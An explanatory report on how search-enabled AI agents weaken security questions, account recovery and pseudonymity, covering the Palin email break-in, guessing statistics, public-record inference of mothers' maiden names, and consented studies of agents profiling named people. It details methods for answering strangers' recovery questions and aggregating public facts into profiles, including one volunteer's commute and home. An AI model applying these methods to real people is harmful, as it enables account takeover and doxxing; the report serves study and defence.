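# How AI models with web search weaken security questions, account recovery and anonymity

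## Personal facts as proof of identity

Knowledge-based authentication means checking who someone is by asking for personal facts, such as a mother's maiden name, a first school or the size of a car payment. Banks, email providers and phone companies rely on it, often for account recovery, which lets users back in after they lose a password or device. The method works as long as strangers can't find the facts or don't bother to look. Online anonymity often depends on the same conditions, since people who write under a pseudonym tend to reveal enough for a patient reader to work out their name. AI models that search the web can now do this work in minutes for a few dollars. How much that changes depends on what anyone could already do with a search engine. A break-in from 2008 is a useful first example because the intruder described it himself and a court later examined the evidence.

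On 16 September 2008 David Kernell, a 20-year-old student in Tennessee, took over the personal Yahoo email account of Sarah Palin, then governor of Alaska and the Republican candidate for vice president. He claimed to have forgotten the password and answered the recovery page's questions about Palin's birthday, her ZIP code and where she had met her husband, without exploiting any flaw in Yahoo's software. eWeek reported that he found the answers through Wikipedia and Google. The question about her husband took the most work. In a confession posted to 4chan as "Rubico", which iTnews quoted in *Hacker answered personal questions to steal Palin password*, Kernell described finding out that the couple had met at high school and then trying different wordings until "Wasilla high" matched. Palin herself had said in her speech to the Republican convention that they began dating at high school in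 Wasilla, as the Taipei Times (2008) pointed out.

The whole process took 45 minutes, according to The Washington Times (2008). Kernell read the mail, put screenshots on a public website and posted the new password so that others could get in. A jury convicted him of unauthorised access, a misdemeanour, and of obstruction of justice, after evidence that he had deleted records. The judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice announcement *Tennessee Man Sentenced for Illegally Accessing Former Governor Sarah Palin's E-Mail Account*.

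A check like Yahoo's assumes that only the account holder can answer its questions. Palin could presumably have answered them all, but so could anyone with a search engine and most of an hour. People forget whether they once typed "Wasilla high" or "Wasilla High School", so a service has to allow some wrong answers to let its real customers in, and Kernell needed those extra attempts. The Washington Times wanted Yahoo to let people write their own questions. That might have kept Kernell out, but people who have to invent a question will probably choose another fact about their own lives.

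### Two forms of the check

In static knowledge-based authentication, a service asks the customer a few questions when the account is new, stores the answers, and asks the same questions later to check the customer's identity. Security questions are the familiar example, and they are mainly used online to reset passwords. In *The Curse of the Secret Question*, published on Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier called them "a backup password". An attacker can attack the weaker of the two passwords, so a long random password doesn't protect an account that can be reset with a pet's name.

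In the dynamic form, an identity verification company generates the questions on the spot instead of agreeing them with the customer beforehand. The applicant gives a name, an address and a date of birth, and the company bases the questions on the matching records (credit reports, transaction histories, vehicle registrations, marketing data). The industry calls these "out-of-wallet" questions, because a thief who has stolen a wallet won't usually find the answers in it. They suit new account applications because they need no earlier relationship with the customer. The applicant normally gets only a few attempts and a short time to reply, on the assumption that looking up the answers would take longer.

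Call centres also use these checks, and there the result depends partly on who answers the phone. In Krebs on Security (2017), the journalist Brian Krebs described testing the firms that held his family's money. Most agreed to add a PIN or passphrase to the account. Krebs then called, claimed to have forgotten the phrase and asked for another way to prove his identity, and many of the phone staff failed the test. He eventually moved the investments to a firm that required a branch visit with ID. This is one person's anecdote, but it illustrates a common weakness. A strong check gives little protection if staff will replace it with a weaker one on request.

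US bank regulators distinguished between the two kinds of question fairly early. Slides from the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits, say anybody could answer "simple" challenge questions by searching for the customer online or visiting their social media page, and recommend out-of-wallet questions instead. In a letter to banks, the FDIC (2011) added that certain challenge questions should no longer count as effective controls. Six years later, some banks and brokerages were still asking about high school mascots. In Claims Journal's *Banks Using Outdated Security Questions* (2017), Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the reliance on questions "absolutely brain-dead". She blamed banks that weren't equipped to use anything else and regulators that didn't require them to, but the financial institutions disagreed with her.

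### A short history

*What Is Your Mother's Maiden Name?*, an article in the journal *Feminist Media Histories*, traces security questions in North America to Irish immigrant banking in mid-nineteenth-century New York. Banks at the time identified customers by comparing signatures, but many customers of the Emigrant Industrial Savings Bank could not write. The bank therefore recorded personal details in a "test book" and clerks asked customers about them, according to the essay *Online Security Questions Are Not Very Effective. I Still Love Them*, which draws on research by Bonnie Ruberg of the University of California, Irvine.

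In 1882 the Sacramento banker Frank Miller published a telegraphic code in which the codeword GUINEAPIG introduced the mother's maiden name as proof of identity. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out in *Frank Miller* that the code had no codewords for most family names, so the sender would almost certainly have had to send the name uncoded, where any eavesdropper would notice it.

In a 1906 speech to a section of the American Bankers Association, the Baltimore banker William M. Hayden described his institution's signature cards for new accounts, which had spaces for birthplace, residence, occupation, age and mother's maiden name. Hayden thought the maiden name a "strong test of identity", since people outside the family rarely knew it and even genuine customers were "often unprepared for this question". He also remarked that people outside the family rarely tried to withdraw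 a customer's money. That weakens his case for the test, because the remaining potential impostors were relatives, who knew the answer.

Bankers trusted personal facts as proof of identity for a long time. *Bank Plans to Stop Cashing of Cheques by Unauthorised People* (Star, Christchurch, 1925) reported that an Ontario bank had started asking for the mother's maiden name along with the specimen signature. People regarded the system as nearly "burglar-proof" because few of us know the maiden names of even our closest friends' mothers. That judgment seems fair for 1925. Websites later adopted the same questions, which became ubiquitous, according to Diebel (2017), after a 2005 recommendation from the council of US bank regulators. By then, people could find much of this information with a search engine.

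### Private is not the same as secret

The US standards agency NIST has since stopped recognising security questions as authenticators. Its main reason, given in *Authenticators and Verifiers*, is that the questions often rely on information that is "private but not secret".

A fact is private if its owner would rather strangers didn't look for it or share it, and secret if only the people who need to know it do. Many people consider a maiden name private, but it isn't secret, because aunts and cousins know it, as does anyone who has read the right wedding announcement. A good password is secret from the moment its owner creates it, and the owner can replace it if it leaks.

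NIST's two further reasons were that people use the same true answer on many sites, so a leak at one site exposes the others, and that services often can't protect the stored answers properly. Services normally store passwords as hashes, scrambled versions that nobody can practically turn back into the original. A hash only works for exact matches, since "Central High" and "Central High School" produce unrelated results. A service that wants to accept both often has to store the answer in readable form, and anyone who steals the database can then read it. In 2016, for example, Yahoo disclosed a breach of about 500 million accounts, and it had left some of the security questions unencrypted. Salon (2022) repeats a complaint from the time that a stolen mother's maiden name is harder to change than a stolen password.

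### Who is guessing

Attacks on security questions can be trawling or targeted. In a trawling attack, the attacker tries popular answers on many accounts without knowing who owns them, such as common surnames for the maiden name or blue for the favourite colour. Limiting each account to a few attempts only slows this down, because the attacker tries the most likely answers and moves on to the next account. In a targeted attack, the attacker researches one known person to answer as them. Web search adds almost nothing to trawling, which needs only a list of common answers. It does help targeted attacks, but how much depends largely on who the attacker is.

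Kernell had never met Palin, so he had to look up every personal fact he used. The obstacle for a stranger is the effort this takes. The Washington Times wrote at the time that finding such facts about a less public person would take longer but could still be done.

An acquaintance has far less to look up than a stranger, and banks faced this problem long before web search. Between October 1907 and March 1908, a man named Farley used eleven forged drafts to withdraw money from another man's savings account in New York. He had obtained the depositor's bank book, and he came from the same town in Ireland, so he could answer the teller's test questions about the depositor's age, occupation and family. In *Kenny v. Harlem Savings Bank*, Judge Giegerich (1909) noted that the forged signatures looked nothing like the real ones. The teller admitted that he had doubted Farley every time but had paid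 him because of the book and the answers.

The court ordered a new trial. Lehman, dissenting in *Kenny v. Harlem Savings Bank*, thought the bank had been careful enough, but he also described the flaw in relying on personal facts. He wrote that knowledge of the answers was "supposed to be confined to the plaintiff" and was certainly confined to him "and his own intimates". Five months later the same court decided *Siegel v. State Bank*, in which a relative had taken a depositor's pass book, forged his name and reportedly answered the test questions, although Bijur (1910) recorded that the bank's staff could not swear they had asked them. Acquaintances don't always know the answers; the essay on security questions cites a 2009 finding that they could predict them 17 percent of the time.

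The remaining attacker is a criminal with breached data. This person may never have heard of the victim and does not need to search, because the stolen file already contains the answers or the credit records from which the questions are drawn. Out-of-wallet questions work badly against this attacker because they test for access to certain records, which the thief has after a breach.

A model that searches the web should most help a stranger trying to answer someone's security questions, because it can find some of the facts that the person's cousin would already know. It should help the cousin less, and it adds little for a thief who already has the answers on file.

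### What a search-enabled agent does

A language model by itself answers from information stored in its parameters during training. It does well on questions about a senator because thousands of pages in its training text repeated the same facts. That text probably contained almost nothing about a small-town dentist, so if the model answers a question about one, it may well make something up. Its information also stops at the date when the developer finished collecting the text.

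A search-enabled agent is a model of the same kind running in a loop with a search tool. It first plans which facts it needs and what sort of page might hold them. Then it searches, reads some of the results and connects them with what it already has, for instance by checking whether the age and employer on one page fit the person on another. This usually produces a new lead or exposes a gap, so the agent changes its plan and searches again, until it has an answer or runs out of budget. Investigators call this open-source intelligence, or OSINT, which means collecting and connecting openly available information. Kernell did the same by hand. He looked up the easy facts on his list, learned "high school" from further reading, and continued until he had the name of the school.

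Unlike a search engine, an agent can connect facts from different pages. If one page gives a person's name and employer, and another shows that the employer's only office is in a particular town, the agent can infer where the person works. A model working from memory would need to have learned both facts in training, which is unlikely for an ordinary private person. Agents also go wrong at this step, because two people can share a name, and an early false match will affect every later search.

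The difference between recalling personal details and looking them up also affects which defences work. Training a model not to recite personal details from memory achieves little if the model can search for them. Taking down a web page hampers an agent that relies on live search, but it doesn't change a model that has already been trained.

### Obscurity and uplift

Practical obscurity is the protection a fact has because finding it takes more effort than most people will spend. The term goes back to a 1989 decision of the US Supreme Court, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. The court let the FBI withhold a person's compiled criminal record, even though the separate entries might be in public files, because collecting them would otherwise have required a diligent search through courthouses and police stations around the country. Most security answers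 and most pseudonyms have only this protection.

Re-identification means finding the real name behind a pseudonymous account or an anonymised text. People re-identified Kernell after he told his story as "Rubico". Within nine days of the break-in, The Washington Times reported that the website ZDNet had linked the name to him; an email address he left in his posts had led people to his social networking profiles. Doxxing means exposing someone's identity, address or other personal details against their will. Kernell doxxed Palin when he put her personal information on a public site. Either can happen without the other, since a researcher can re-identify someone without publishing the name or harming anyone, and a person who already knows someone's details can post them without any investigation.

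Whether AI makes any of this worse depends on uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the other tools available, given the same time and money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person with a search engine and an hour per target can answer the recovery questions of 20 people in 100, and that the same person with an agent and the same hour can do it for 50. The uplift is 30 people in 100. We would learn very little from the 50 without knowing the 20. Similarly, we learn little from a demonstration in which an agent finds somebody's home address, because the address may have been the first result of an ordinary search.

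The choice of baseline can also decide how much an agent seems to add. An agent looks formidable compared with a person who has no internet, less so compared with someone who already subscribes to a people-search site, and it may add nothing for someone who has a stolen database. Kernell's 45 minutes are a rough baseline for one very famous target in 2008. An agent that found the same answers in two minutes would have got him into the same mailbox 43 minutes sooner. But at 45 minutes each, a thousand people would take 750 hours, or nearly nineteen weeks of full-time work, even if all of them were as easy to look up as a candidate for vice president. Few attackers would do that much work to get into a thousand ordinary email accounts, but they could run many copies of an agent at once.

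## How guessable security answers were before AI agents

David Kernell researched his target, but a trawling attacker skips that step and guesses very common answers. One short formula applies to both attacks and can be used to show why a question with thousands of possible answers can still be easy to guess.

### A formula for guessing

List the possible answers to a security question from the most common to the rarest. Let p₁ be the share of people who give the first answer, p₂ the share who give the second, and so on. An attacker who knows the list and has k guesses should try the top k answers, and the chance that one of them is right is

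λₖ = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

Bonneau, Just and Matthews, in *What's in a Name?* (2010), call this the marginal success rate. Nothing below the kth answer affects it.

The more familiar measure of a secret is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which gives the average uncertainty in bits. A secret with H bits of entropy is as uncertain as a random pick from 2ᴴ equally likely answers. Because the average includes rare answers that no attacker would try, it makes a question look safer than it is.

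Entropy can make security answers look much harder to guess than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site asks for a favourite food. Pizza accounts for 20 percent of the answers, two other dishes for 5 percent each, and 700 more dishes for 0.1 percent each. The entropy is about 7.9 bits, the same as for a random pick from 234 equally likely dishes. Three guesses would succeed 1.3 percent of the time against those 234 dishes, but guessing the site's three most common answers would succeed 30 percent of the time, about 23 times as often.

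Entropy can overstate the difficulty of guessing an answer on the first try by any amount. Bonneau and colleagues construct a case in which one answer has a probability of one half and an enormous number of very rare answers share the rest. Adding more rare answers raises the entropy without limit, yet the first guess still works half the time. Entropy never understates the difficulty of a single guess, because the probability of the most common answer, p₁, is always at least 1/2ᴴ, where H is the entropy in bits.

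The formula log₂(k/λₖ) measures resistance to guessing in bits, where λₖ is the success rate of k guesses. For the food question, it gives log₂(3/0.3), or 3.3 bits. Three guesses succeed 30% of the time, as they would against ten equally likely answers.

### What research does to the list

The list above describes a whole population. An attacker who has learned something about the target should instead use the list for people who fit that evidence, replacing p(x) with p(x | E), where E is whatever the attacker has found. The attacker then sorts the new list and applies the same formula.

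Weak evidence about a person changes a guesser's list of likely answers only a little. For example, first names and surnames tend to go together, and Bonneau and colleagues estimated that knowing a person's ethnicity may roughly double a guesser's efficiency.

Strong evidence can change it completely. Say the target's true answer is laksa, one of the 0.1 percent dishes, which a trawling attacker would never reach. A researcher finds a page on which someone with the target's name raves about laksa. Suppose such a page exists for 60 percent of the people whose answer really is laksa, and for only 1 in 100,000 of everyone else. By Bayes' rule the probability that laksa is the answer rises from 0.1 percent to

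(0.001 × 0.6) / (0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0.00001) ≈ 98 percent

A secret collapses when the evidence makes one answer so likely that a single guess is enough, no matter how much answers vary across the population.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a misleading laksa page turns up for only 1 in 100,000 of the people whose answer is something else. If the target has a common name and the rate is 1 in 1,000, finding such a page makes laksa only 38 percent likely to be the answer. Much of the skill in a targeted attack is therefore making sure that a page is about the right person.

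Research also finds no answer for many people. If it produces an answer for a share f of the targets, with precision q, and the attacker tries popular answers on the rest, the overall success rate is roughly f·q + (1 − f)·λₖ. With f at 40 percent, q at 90 percent and λ₃ at 30 percent, as for the food question, the rate is 54 percent. Better search tools should mostly raise f. To measure q, researchers must already know the targets' true answers, and few studies have had that data.

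### Guessing names without knowing anyone

In 2010, Bonneau and colleagues used public statistics because they had no real security answers to work with. These included name counts from twelve countries, pet registrations from three American cities, lists of schools, and the names on 269 million public Facebook profiles. Counting names made sense because roughly 70 percent of the questions in an earlier collection of about 500, which people had written for themselves, asked for the name of a person, a pet or a place.

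Their figures convert to the following success rates for an attacker with three guesses per account. The third column shows the rate expected from the entropy.

| Answer | Entropy (bits) | Success expected from entropy | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean surname | 4.6 | 12% | 46% |
| UK city | 8.5 | 0.8% | 14% |
| US school mascot | 8.1 | 1.1% | 13% |
| US male first name | 9.4 | 0.4% | 8% |
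| Los Angeles pet name | 11.7 | 0.09% | 3% |
| US surname | 14.9 | 0.01% | 2% |
| UK primary school | 13.8 | 0.02% | 0.07% |

Three guesses are about 30 times as likely to find an American's surname as a British person's primary school, even though surnames have higher entropy. The many rare surnames raise the entropy, but a guesser can start with common ones such as Smith. No primary school has taught more than a tiny share of the British population.

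Apart from primary schools and full names, almost every type of answer had about 8 effective bits of security or fewer. At 8 bits, an attacker with three guesses gets into 1 account in 84, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *Secret Questions* (2010). At that rate, an attacker with a list of 100,000 usernames would get into about 1,200 accounts.

These estimates assume honest answers from an average member of the public. The names common among a particular bank's customers may differ from those common in the whole country, and some customers will give false answers. Bonneau and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested any answers people had actually registered.

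One proposed partial fix is for the service to reject some of the most common answers and ask a different question. Rejecting 10 percent of surnames overall would add 3.6 bits of security, making an attacker about twelve times less likely to succeed within three guesses, but the service would have to reject "Smith" 94 percent of the time. This doesn't help against an attacker who has looked up the answer.

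### Real answers at Google

Five years later, Bonneau and researchers at Google studied answers that people had actually given. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) describes their data set as the first large real-world one of its kind. Their conference slides put it at hundreds of millions of answers, with more than 100,000 in each group they analysed. To measure how well people remembered their answers, they used about 11 million account recovery claims from 2013.

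The success rates varied a lot by question and language. Most of the figures below come from *New Research* (2015), a summary that two of the researchers, Bursztein and Caron, wrote for Google's security blog. The frequent flyer figure comes from The Morning Paper's *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (2016), and the single-guess figure for Spanish speakers comes from The Register's *City of birth?* (2015).

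| Question | Users' language | Guesses | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite food | English | 1 | 19.7% |
| Frequent flyer number | English | 1 | 4.2% |
| Father's middle name | Spanish | 1 | about 4% |
| Father's middle name | Spanish | 10 | 21% |
| First teacher's name | Arabic | 10 | nearly 24% |
| City of birth | Korean | 10 | 39% |
| Favourite food | Korean | 10 | 43% |

The top answer for English speakers' favourite food was indeed pizza.

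In 2015, an outside attacker trying popular answers on many accounts could already get a good guessing list without Google's data. The researchers paid 1,000 people on a crowdsourcing site to answer two of the questions, which took less than a day and cost $100, as The Morning Paper reports. The popular answers in that small sample worked very well as guesses for the real accounts.

A single guess at a user's frequent flyer number was right 4.2 percent of the time, even though every genuine number belongs to only one person. This happened because people made numbers up, and many of them made up the same one. The slides describe a similar problem with American phone numbers, some of which had an impossible number of digits. Across the whole data set, the answers were even easier to guess than the real distribution of surnames would suggest, so the 2010 estimates had overstated how secure the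 questions were.

It is less clear how many people give false answers to try to make them harder to guess. Bursztein and Caron put it at 37 percent of people, but the wording of the paper's abstract fits better with 37 percent of those who admitted to giving false answers, which would be a smaller group.

A false answer can still protect an account. Someone who enters a random string as their mother's maiden name, and stores it with their passwords, is safe from both kinds of attacker, because research can only turn up the true name and a random string is hard to guess. The people in Google's data mostly relied on memory, and they chose fake answers that other people also choose. Those answers still stop an attacker who looks up the true one, but they help an attacker who tries common answers on random accounts.

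Forty percent of English-speaking users in the US also couldn't recall their answers when they needed them, while more than 80 percent succeeded with a code sent by text message and nearly 75 percent with one sent by email. Recall was worst for the questions that looked safest, at 22 percent for a library card number and 9 percent for a frequent flyer number. Tastes also change, and Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea* reports that the success rate for favourite food fell from 74 percent after a month to 53 percent after three months and 47 percent after a year.

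Asking two questions makes the answers harder to guess but also harder to remember. Google never did this, but Bursztein and Caron worked out the results for the two easiest answers to remember, city of birth and father's middle name. With ten guesses, an attacker would get the city right 6.9 percent of the time, the middle name 14.6 percent of the time, and both only 1 percent of the time. Real users would remember both 59 percent of the time.

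The 1 percent comes from multiplying 6.9 percent by 14.6 percent, which assumes the two answers are unrelated. That assumption is reasonable for a trawling attacker but not for a targeted one, since a family tree that gives someone's birthplace is quite likely to give the father's full name as well. A second question is therefore the same burden on real users whichever attack they face, but it protects them much less against a targeted one.

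None of the percentages in the Google study is a rate of stolen accounts. Most companies limit the number of attempts, so ten guesses is more than an attacker would usually get, and Google also required more than a correct answer before handing over an account. The study is the best evidence there is on what trawling could achieve against real answers, but all its guessing was statistical, so it didn't measure what a person could find out about a named user.

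### Looking up strangers

*Messin' with Texas* (2005) was the first serious test of that kind, and it looked at the mother's maiden name. Griffith and Jakobsson tried to work out the maiden names for as many Texans as possible, using only public records. State marriage records from 1966 to 2002 listed brides' maiden names, and comparing these records with birth records let the researchers narrow down which couples might be a given person's parents.

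For an attacker who knew nothing about the target, the mothers' maiden names in the database had 12.92 bits of entropy. Knowing the target's surname barely helped if it was Smith, which still left 12.18 bits, but Evangelista left only 5.08 and Aadnesen left zero, because only one maiden name was possible. For about 1 percent of the people in the birth records, the surname alone was enough to determine the maiden name.

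Adding the year and county of birth, and assuming that the parents had married there within the previous five years, left only one possible maiden name for the mothers of 2,355,828 people, or 30 percent of the birth records. For 47.5 percent of the records, at most one bit of uncertainty remained, so a first guess would be right at least half the time if the assumptions held. Men named after their fathers were the most exposed, because a suffix such as "Jr." reveals the father's first name. Of the people with such a suffix, 60.5 percent had only one possible maiden name left.

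An attacker doesn't need to find the right marriage to guess a mother's maiden name. Griffith and Jakobsson describe a person with 40 possible sets of parents, where 30 of the brides were called Martinez and 5 Lopez. The name's remaining entropy is 1.35 bits, and guessing Martinez is right 75 percent of the time.

Griffith and Jakobsson estimated that they had found the mothers' maiden names of about 4.1 million Texans. For more than a million of these, all men born between 1923 and 1949, they could read the name directly from birth records, because Texas published the parents' names on those records after 50 years. The state took its online birth index down in October 2000, but other websites had already copied large parts of it, and the researchers used those copies.

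Griffith and Jakobsson inferred those 4.1 million names and didn't check them against known maiden names or the answers banks had on file. If someone's parents married in the next county, or seven years before the birth, the method could produce a single wrong name and count it as certain. They noted that a longer period would give fewer single candidates but more reliable ones. In terms of the formula, they measured f on a large scale but didn't measure q.

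Even so, the study matters for any claim about AI because it shows that two researchers could already run a targeted attack at the scale of a trawling one in 2005. Once the records were on a computer, each additional person took almost no extra work. The attack was limited to one question in one state, and it worked because the government had already put the facts into tables.

No such tables exist for most security questions. Rabkin (2008), in *Personal knowledge questions for fallback authentication*, studied the questions that financial institutions were using. Between November 2007 and February 2008, volunteers with accounts at 20 banks, brokerages and card issuers went through the forgotten-password procedure and wrote down the questions. Rabkin then sorted 215 questions from 11 of the institutions by how an attacker might get the answers.

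Rabkin judged 85 of them guessable, meaning that a single answer would be right for more than 1 percent of Americans. One bank asked for the last name of the customer's favourite president, and about a fifth of the public ranked Lincoln first. A larger group, 144 of the 215, were "attackable": someone who knew the customer's name would have a good chance of finding the answer online. These included 35 that software could answer by reading the standard fields of a Facebook profile, such as the year of graduation. (The paper's text puts this last group at roughly 12 percent of the questions, but 35 of 215 is 16 percent.)

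Questions that people could easily remember were also easier for strangers to look up. Slightly over 70 percent of the memorable questions were attackable, compared with 25 percent of those that Rabkin thought most people would forget. The forgettable answers were harder to find, rather than harder to guess as in Google's study, because people seldom publish facts that they can't recall.

Rabkin concluded that security questions owed their strength to "the hardness of an information-retrieval problem" and expected them to weaken as search improved. In 2008, software could copy a fact from a form, but people were much better at questions that took two steps. To find someone's high school mascot, for example, an attacker has to find out which school the person attended and then look up its mascot. The 109 attackable questions that still needed a person are the ones to watch as AI agents gain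 web search.

Rabkin's study classed two thirds of the questions as attackable, but this is not a success rate, because nobody in the study tried to answer a question about a real customer. The categories rest on one researcher's judgement, and Rabkin declined to put a probability on "attackable" because so much depends on the target and on the attacker's persistence.

### People who know the target

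The older studies checked guesses by friends, partners and colleagues against known answers. Rabkin cites a 1991 experiment by Haga and Zviran in which people answered 20 personal questions and their romantic partners tried to guess the answers. With one guess per question, the partners were right 38 percent of the time, about half as often as the people themselves. The banks in Rabkin's survey still used half of the 20 questions, almost word for word.

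Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009), in *It's no secret*, ran the best-known test of this kind, using the security questions from AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo webmail. Participants answered the questions, and their acquaintances then tried to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their email passwords guessed correctly 17 percent of the time, the rate mentioned earlier.

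Trusted acquaintances had a 28 percent success rate at guessing the answers in a study of 130 people, according to the press report quoted in Memex's *Are Your "Secret Questions" Too Easily Answered?* The trade site Dark Reading, in *Study: 'Secret Security Questions' Can Be Guessed By Insiders*, ties that rate to Hotmail's questions, so the gap between trusted and untrusted guessers may partly reflect which questions they faced.

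Schechter and colleagues also tested guessing without any knowledge of the person. They tried up to five of the other participants' most popular answers to each question and found the right one 13 percent of the time. Untrusted acquaintances did only slightly better, at 17 percent. However, the participants came from the same area, which made their answers more alike. For example, five guesses matched 57 percent of the answers about a favourite sports team and 30 percent of those about a favourite town.

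Participants forgot 20 percent of their own answers within six months. Google's users forgot theirs at twice that rate, perhaps because many had set up their questions much longer ago. The experiment is strong evidence because the researchers had the true answers and could check guesses against them. It is less useful for judging AI because the guessers already knew the people whose answers they were guessing.

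In 2008, Rabkin asked for a standard benchmark in which people or software would try to answer personal questions about a set of users, and researchers would count the correct answers. None of these studies measures how well a stranger could do by researching the users. If an agent now answered 30 percent of such questions about people it knew only by name, it would do better than the untrusted acquaintances in the 2009 study, but there would still be no measure of how it compared with a human stranger who did the same research.

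## Experiments in which AI agents profile a named person

Since 2024, several research groups have given an AI model a real person's name and checked what it could find out. Their experiments come close to the benchmark Rabkin asked for in 2008, but they mostly count correct facts of any kind rather than answers to security questions. An agent can collect many such facts without finding the answer to any question a bank would ask.

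### Contact details

Kim, Song and colleagues ran one of the early tests in *When LLMs Go Online* (2025), first released as a preprint in October 2024. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to list computer science professors at ten leading universities and find each one's email address, phone number, office and personal web page. They tested the models in three set-ups: from memory alone, with a search tool that returned only short excerpts, and with extra tools for opening pages and following links.

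With all the tools, GPT-4o named 570 professors. It found the right email address for 95.9 percent of them, the office for 91.2 percent, the web page for 77.7 percent and the phone number for 71.4 percent. The version that only read search excerpts took about nine seconds and cost about two cents per person. The success rates are generous because the researchers asked for each person's details five times and counted a success if any of the five answers matched, while an attacker wouldn't know which answer to believe.

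Working from memory without any tools, Claude listed 1,384 names of professors, and 795 were right. Memory was nearly useless for identifying the students in the professors' research groups, most of whom appear rarely in a model's training text. Once GPT-4o could open web pages, it found 99 percent of the students, and 99 percent of the names it gave were correct. This was mostly a test of reading, since the researchers supplied the professors' web pages and used the student lists on them as the right answers.

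Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*, tested how well models extract personal information from text they are given, without having to search for it. They gave ten models personal profiles and asked for eight kinds of information, including phone numbers, job titles and education. On 100 invented profiles, GPT-4 extracted every email address and 98 percent of the phone numbers. The models beat older software, which looks for patterns such as an @ sign, in almost every comparison, but they were weaker on work history and education. Liu and colleagues mention guessing or resetting security answers as one use for such data. Apart from schools, however, their eight categories include few answers to typical security questions.

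### A profile from a name and an affiliation

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to build whole profiles of 30 consenting first authors from a recent computer science conference. They gave an agent only each person's full name and main affiliation, to simulate an attacker who doesn't know the person but has seen their name on an academic website.

The study sorts facts into three tiers by how much work it takes to get them. Stated facts, such as an email address, appear outright on a page. Inferred facts follow from a single source that doesn't state them. For example, someone who complains in a blog post about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre at junctions in Melbourne, probably lives in Melbourne. Aggregated facts come only from combining sources. If LinkedIn gives a person's workplace and a sports app shows which gym they visit and when, an agent can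 work out their daily route and timetable. A separate group of 60 people rated the aggregated facts as the most invasive, but disagreed widely about whether a stranger who studies public information invades anyone's privacy at all.

The agent works in rounds, up to five per person. At the start of each round, the model reviews the profile so far, identifies what is missing and writes new searches. It scores the excerpts in the results and opens only the promising pages, which keeps the cost down. Then it condenses each page and checks whether the page is about the right person. If so, it follows the links, examines the photographs and compares everything with the profile. It can add facts, replace outdated ones or delete ones that new evidence contradicts. At the end of the round, the model draws conclusions across sources and notes gaps for the next round.

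Chen and colleagues compared the agent with ordinary AI products and with three "human experts", all PhD students in computer science. Two people checked the facts by hand. The last column below is the number of facts multiplied by their accuracy.

| Method | Minutes per person | Facts | Accuracy | Correct facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search | 0.2 | 7.6 | 71% | 5 |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning | 4.6 | 9.2 | 92% | 8 |
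| Agent on Qwen3 Coder | 2.0 | 19.2 | 78% | 15 |
| Agent on GPT-4o | 5.3 | 70.3 | 92% | 65 |
| Agent on GPT-4.1 | 13.5 | 100.7 | 79% | 80 |
| Agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.9 | 95.9 | 93% | 89 |
| Human experts | 18.2 | 15.4 | 100% | 15 |

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report more than 90 percent accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3, but the time and the price come from different models. The $3 figure is for a run on Gemini, which took about 21 minutes on average, longer than the students needed. The agent on GPT-4o finished in about five minutes with the same accuracy, but Chen and colleagues don't give a price for it. The extra time probably makes little difference to an attacker, who can leave the agent running unattended.

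### Six times as many facts as a person

On Gemini, the agent reported six times as many facts as the students in roughly the same time. This may be because it wrote down more facts from each web page, rather than because it was much more capable. The students listed 14.6 pages per person and the agent 12.8, but the students wrote down about one fact per page and the agent seven or eight.

The students may have seen facts they didn't record, since someone who opens a CV to check one detail can see the rest without copying them out. The paper says only that the students performed the same profiling task, so it's hard to know how exhaustive they tried to be. Some of the difference must be real, because a person would get tired of recording a hundred facts about a stranger. But the experiment doesn't show that the agent could reach information the students couldn't.

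It also doesn't show how much either of them missed. The researchers checked the facts the agent reported, which measures its precision. To measure recall, they would have needed a complete list of what was online about each person, and no such list exists.

In *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, Lin, Pi and colleagues compared an AI agent with a human analyst without a time limit. In February 2026 they gave the agent, built on Qwen models, only the names of ten consenting people. The analyst researched the same people and stopped when the profile seemed complete. The analyst took 4.2 hours and the agent took 1.5. The analyst's claims were 95 percent correct and covered 93 percent of the facts on a reference list, compared with 81 percent and 73 percent for the agent's.

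So a patient analyst did better than the agent, though the test favoured the analyst. The reference list came from the manual search, with corrections from the people profiled, so it could easily have left out true facts that only the agent found. The sample of ten people was also very small.

The analyst worked about 14 times as long as the PhD students in the other study. Either study's human baseline would look quite different with the other's stopping rule. Nobody measured how much the analyst had found after 1.5 hours, which we would need to know to calculate uplift at equal time. The analyst had probably found well over a third of the final profile by then, because people tend to find the easy facts first.

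### People who are not academics

Chen and colleagues chose computer scientists as a worst case, partly because they are unusually easy to research. Their universities publish staff pages, conferences publish author lists, and many of them keep personal sites that link to all their other accounts.

They then repeated the experiment with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, using GPT-4.1, and asked the volunteers to check the facts about themselves. The agent found 68 facts per person in six minutes, with 92 percent accuracy. The same model had found 101 facts per person for the computer scientists. This drop of a third is smaller than one might expect, which suggests that most people with some online presence can be profiled this way. The accuracy figures for the two groups aren't directly comparable, because different people did the checking. The second experiment also had no human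 researchers for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much the agent adds.

For one volunteer, the agent went from a personal homepage to a social media account with harmless-looking posts about hobbies. The location tags on the posts clustered around cafés near a workplace in one city and, at weekends, in another city. The posts also included regular visits to expensive restaurants. From these details the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and an approximate income bracket, and the volunteer confirmed all of it. The researchers picked this example, so we can't tell from it how often the agent gets similar results.

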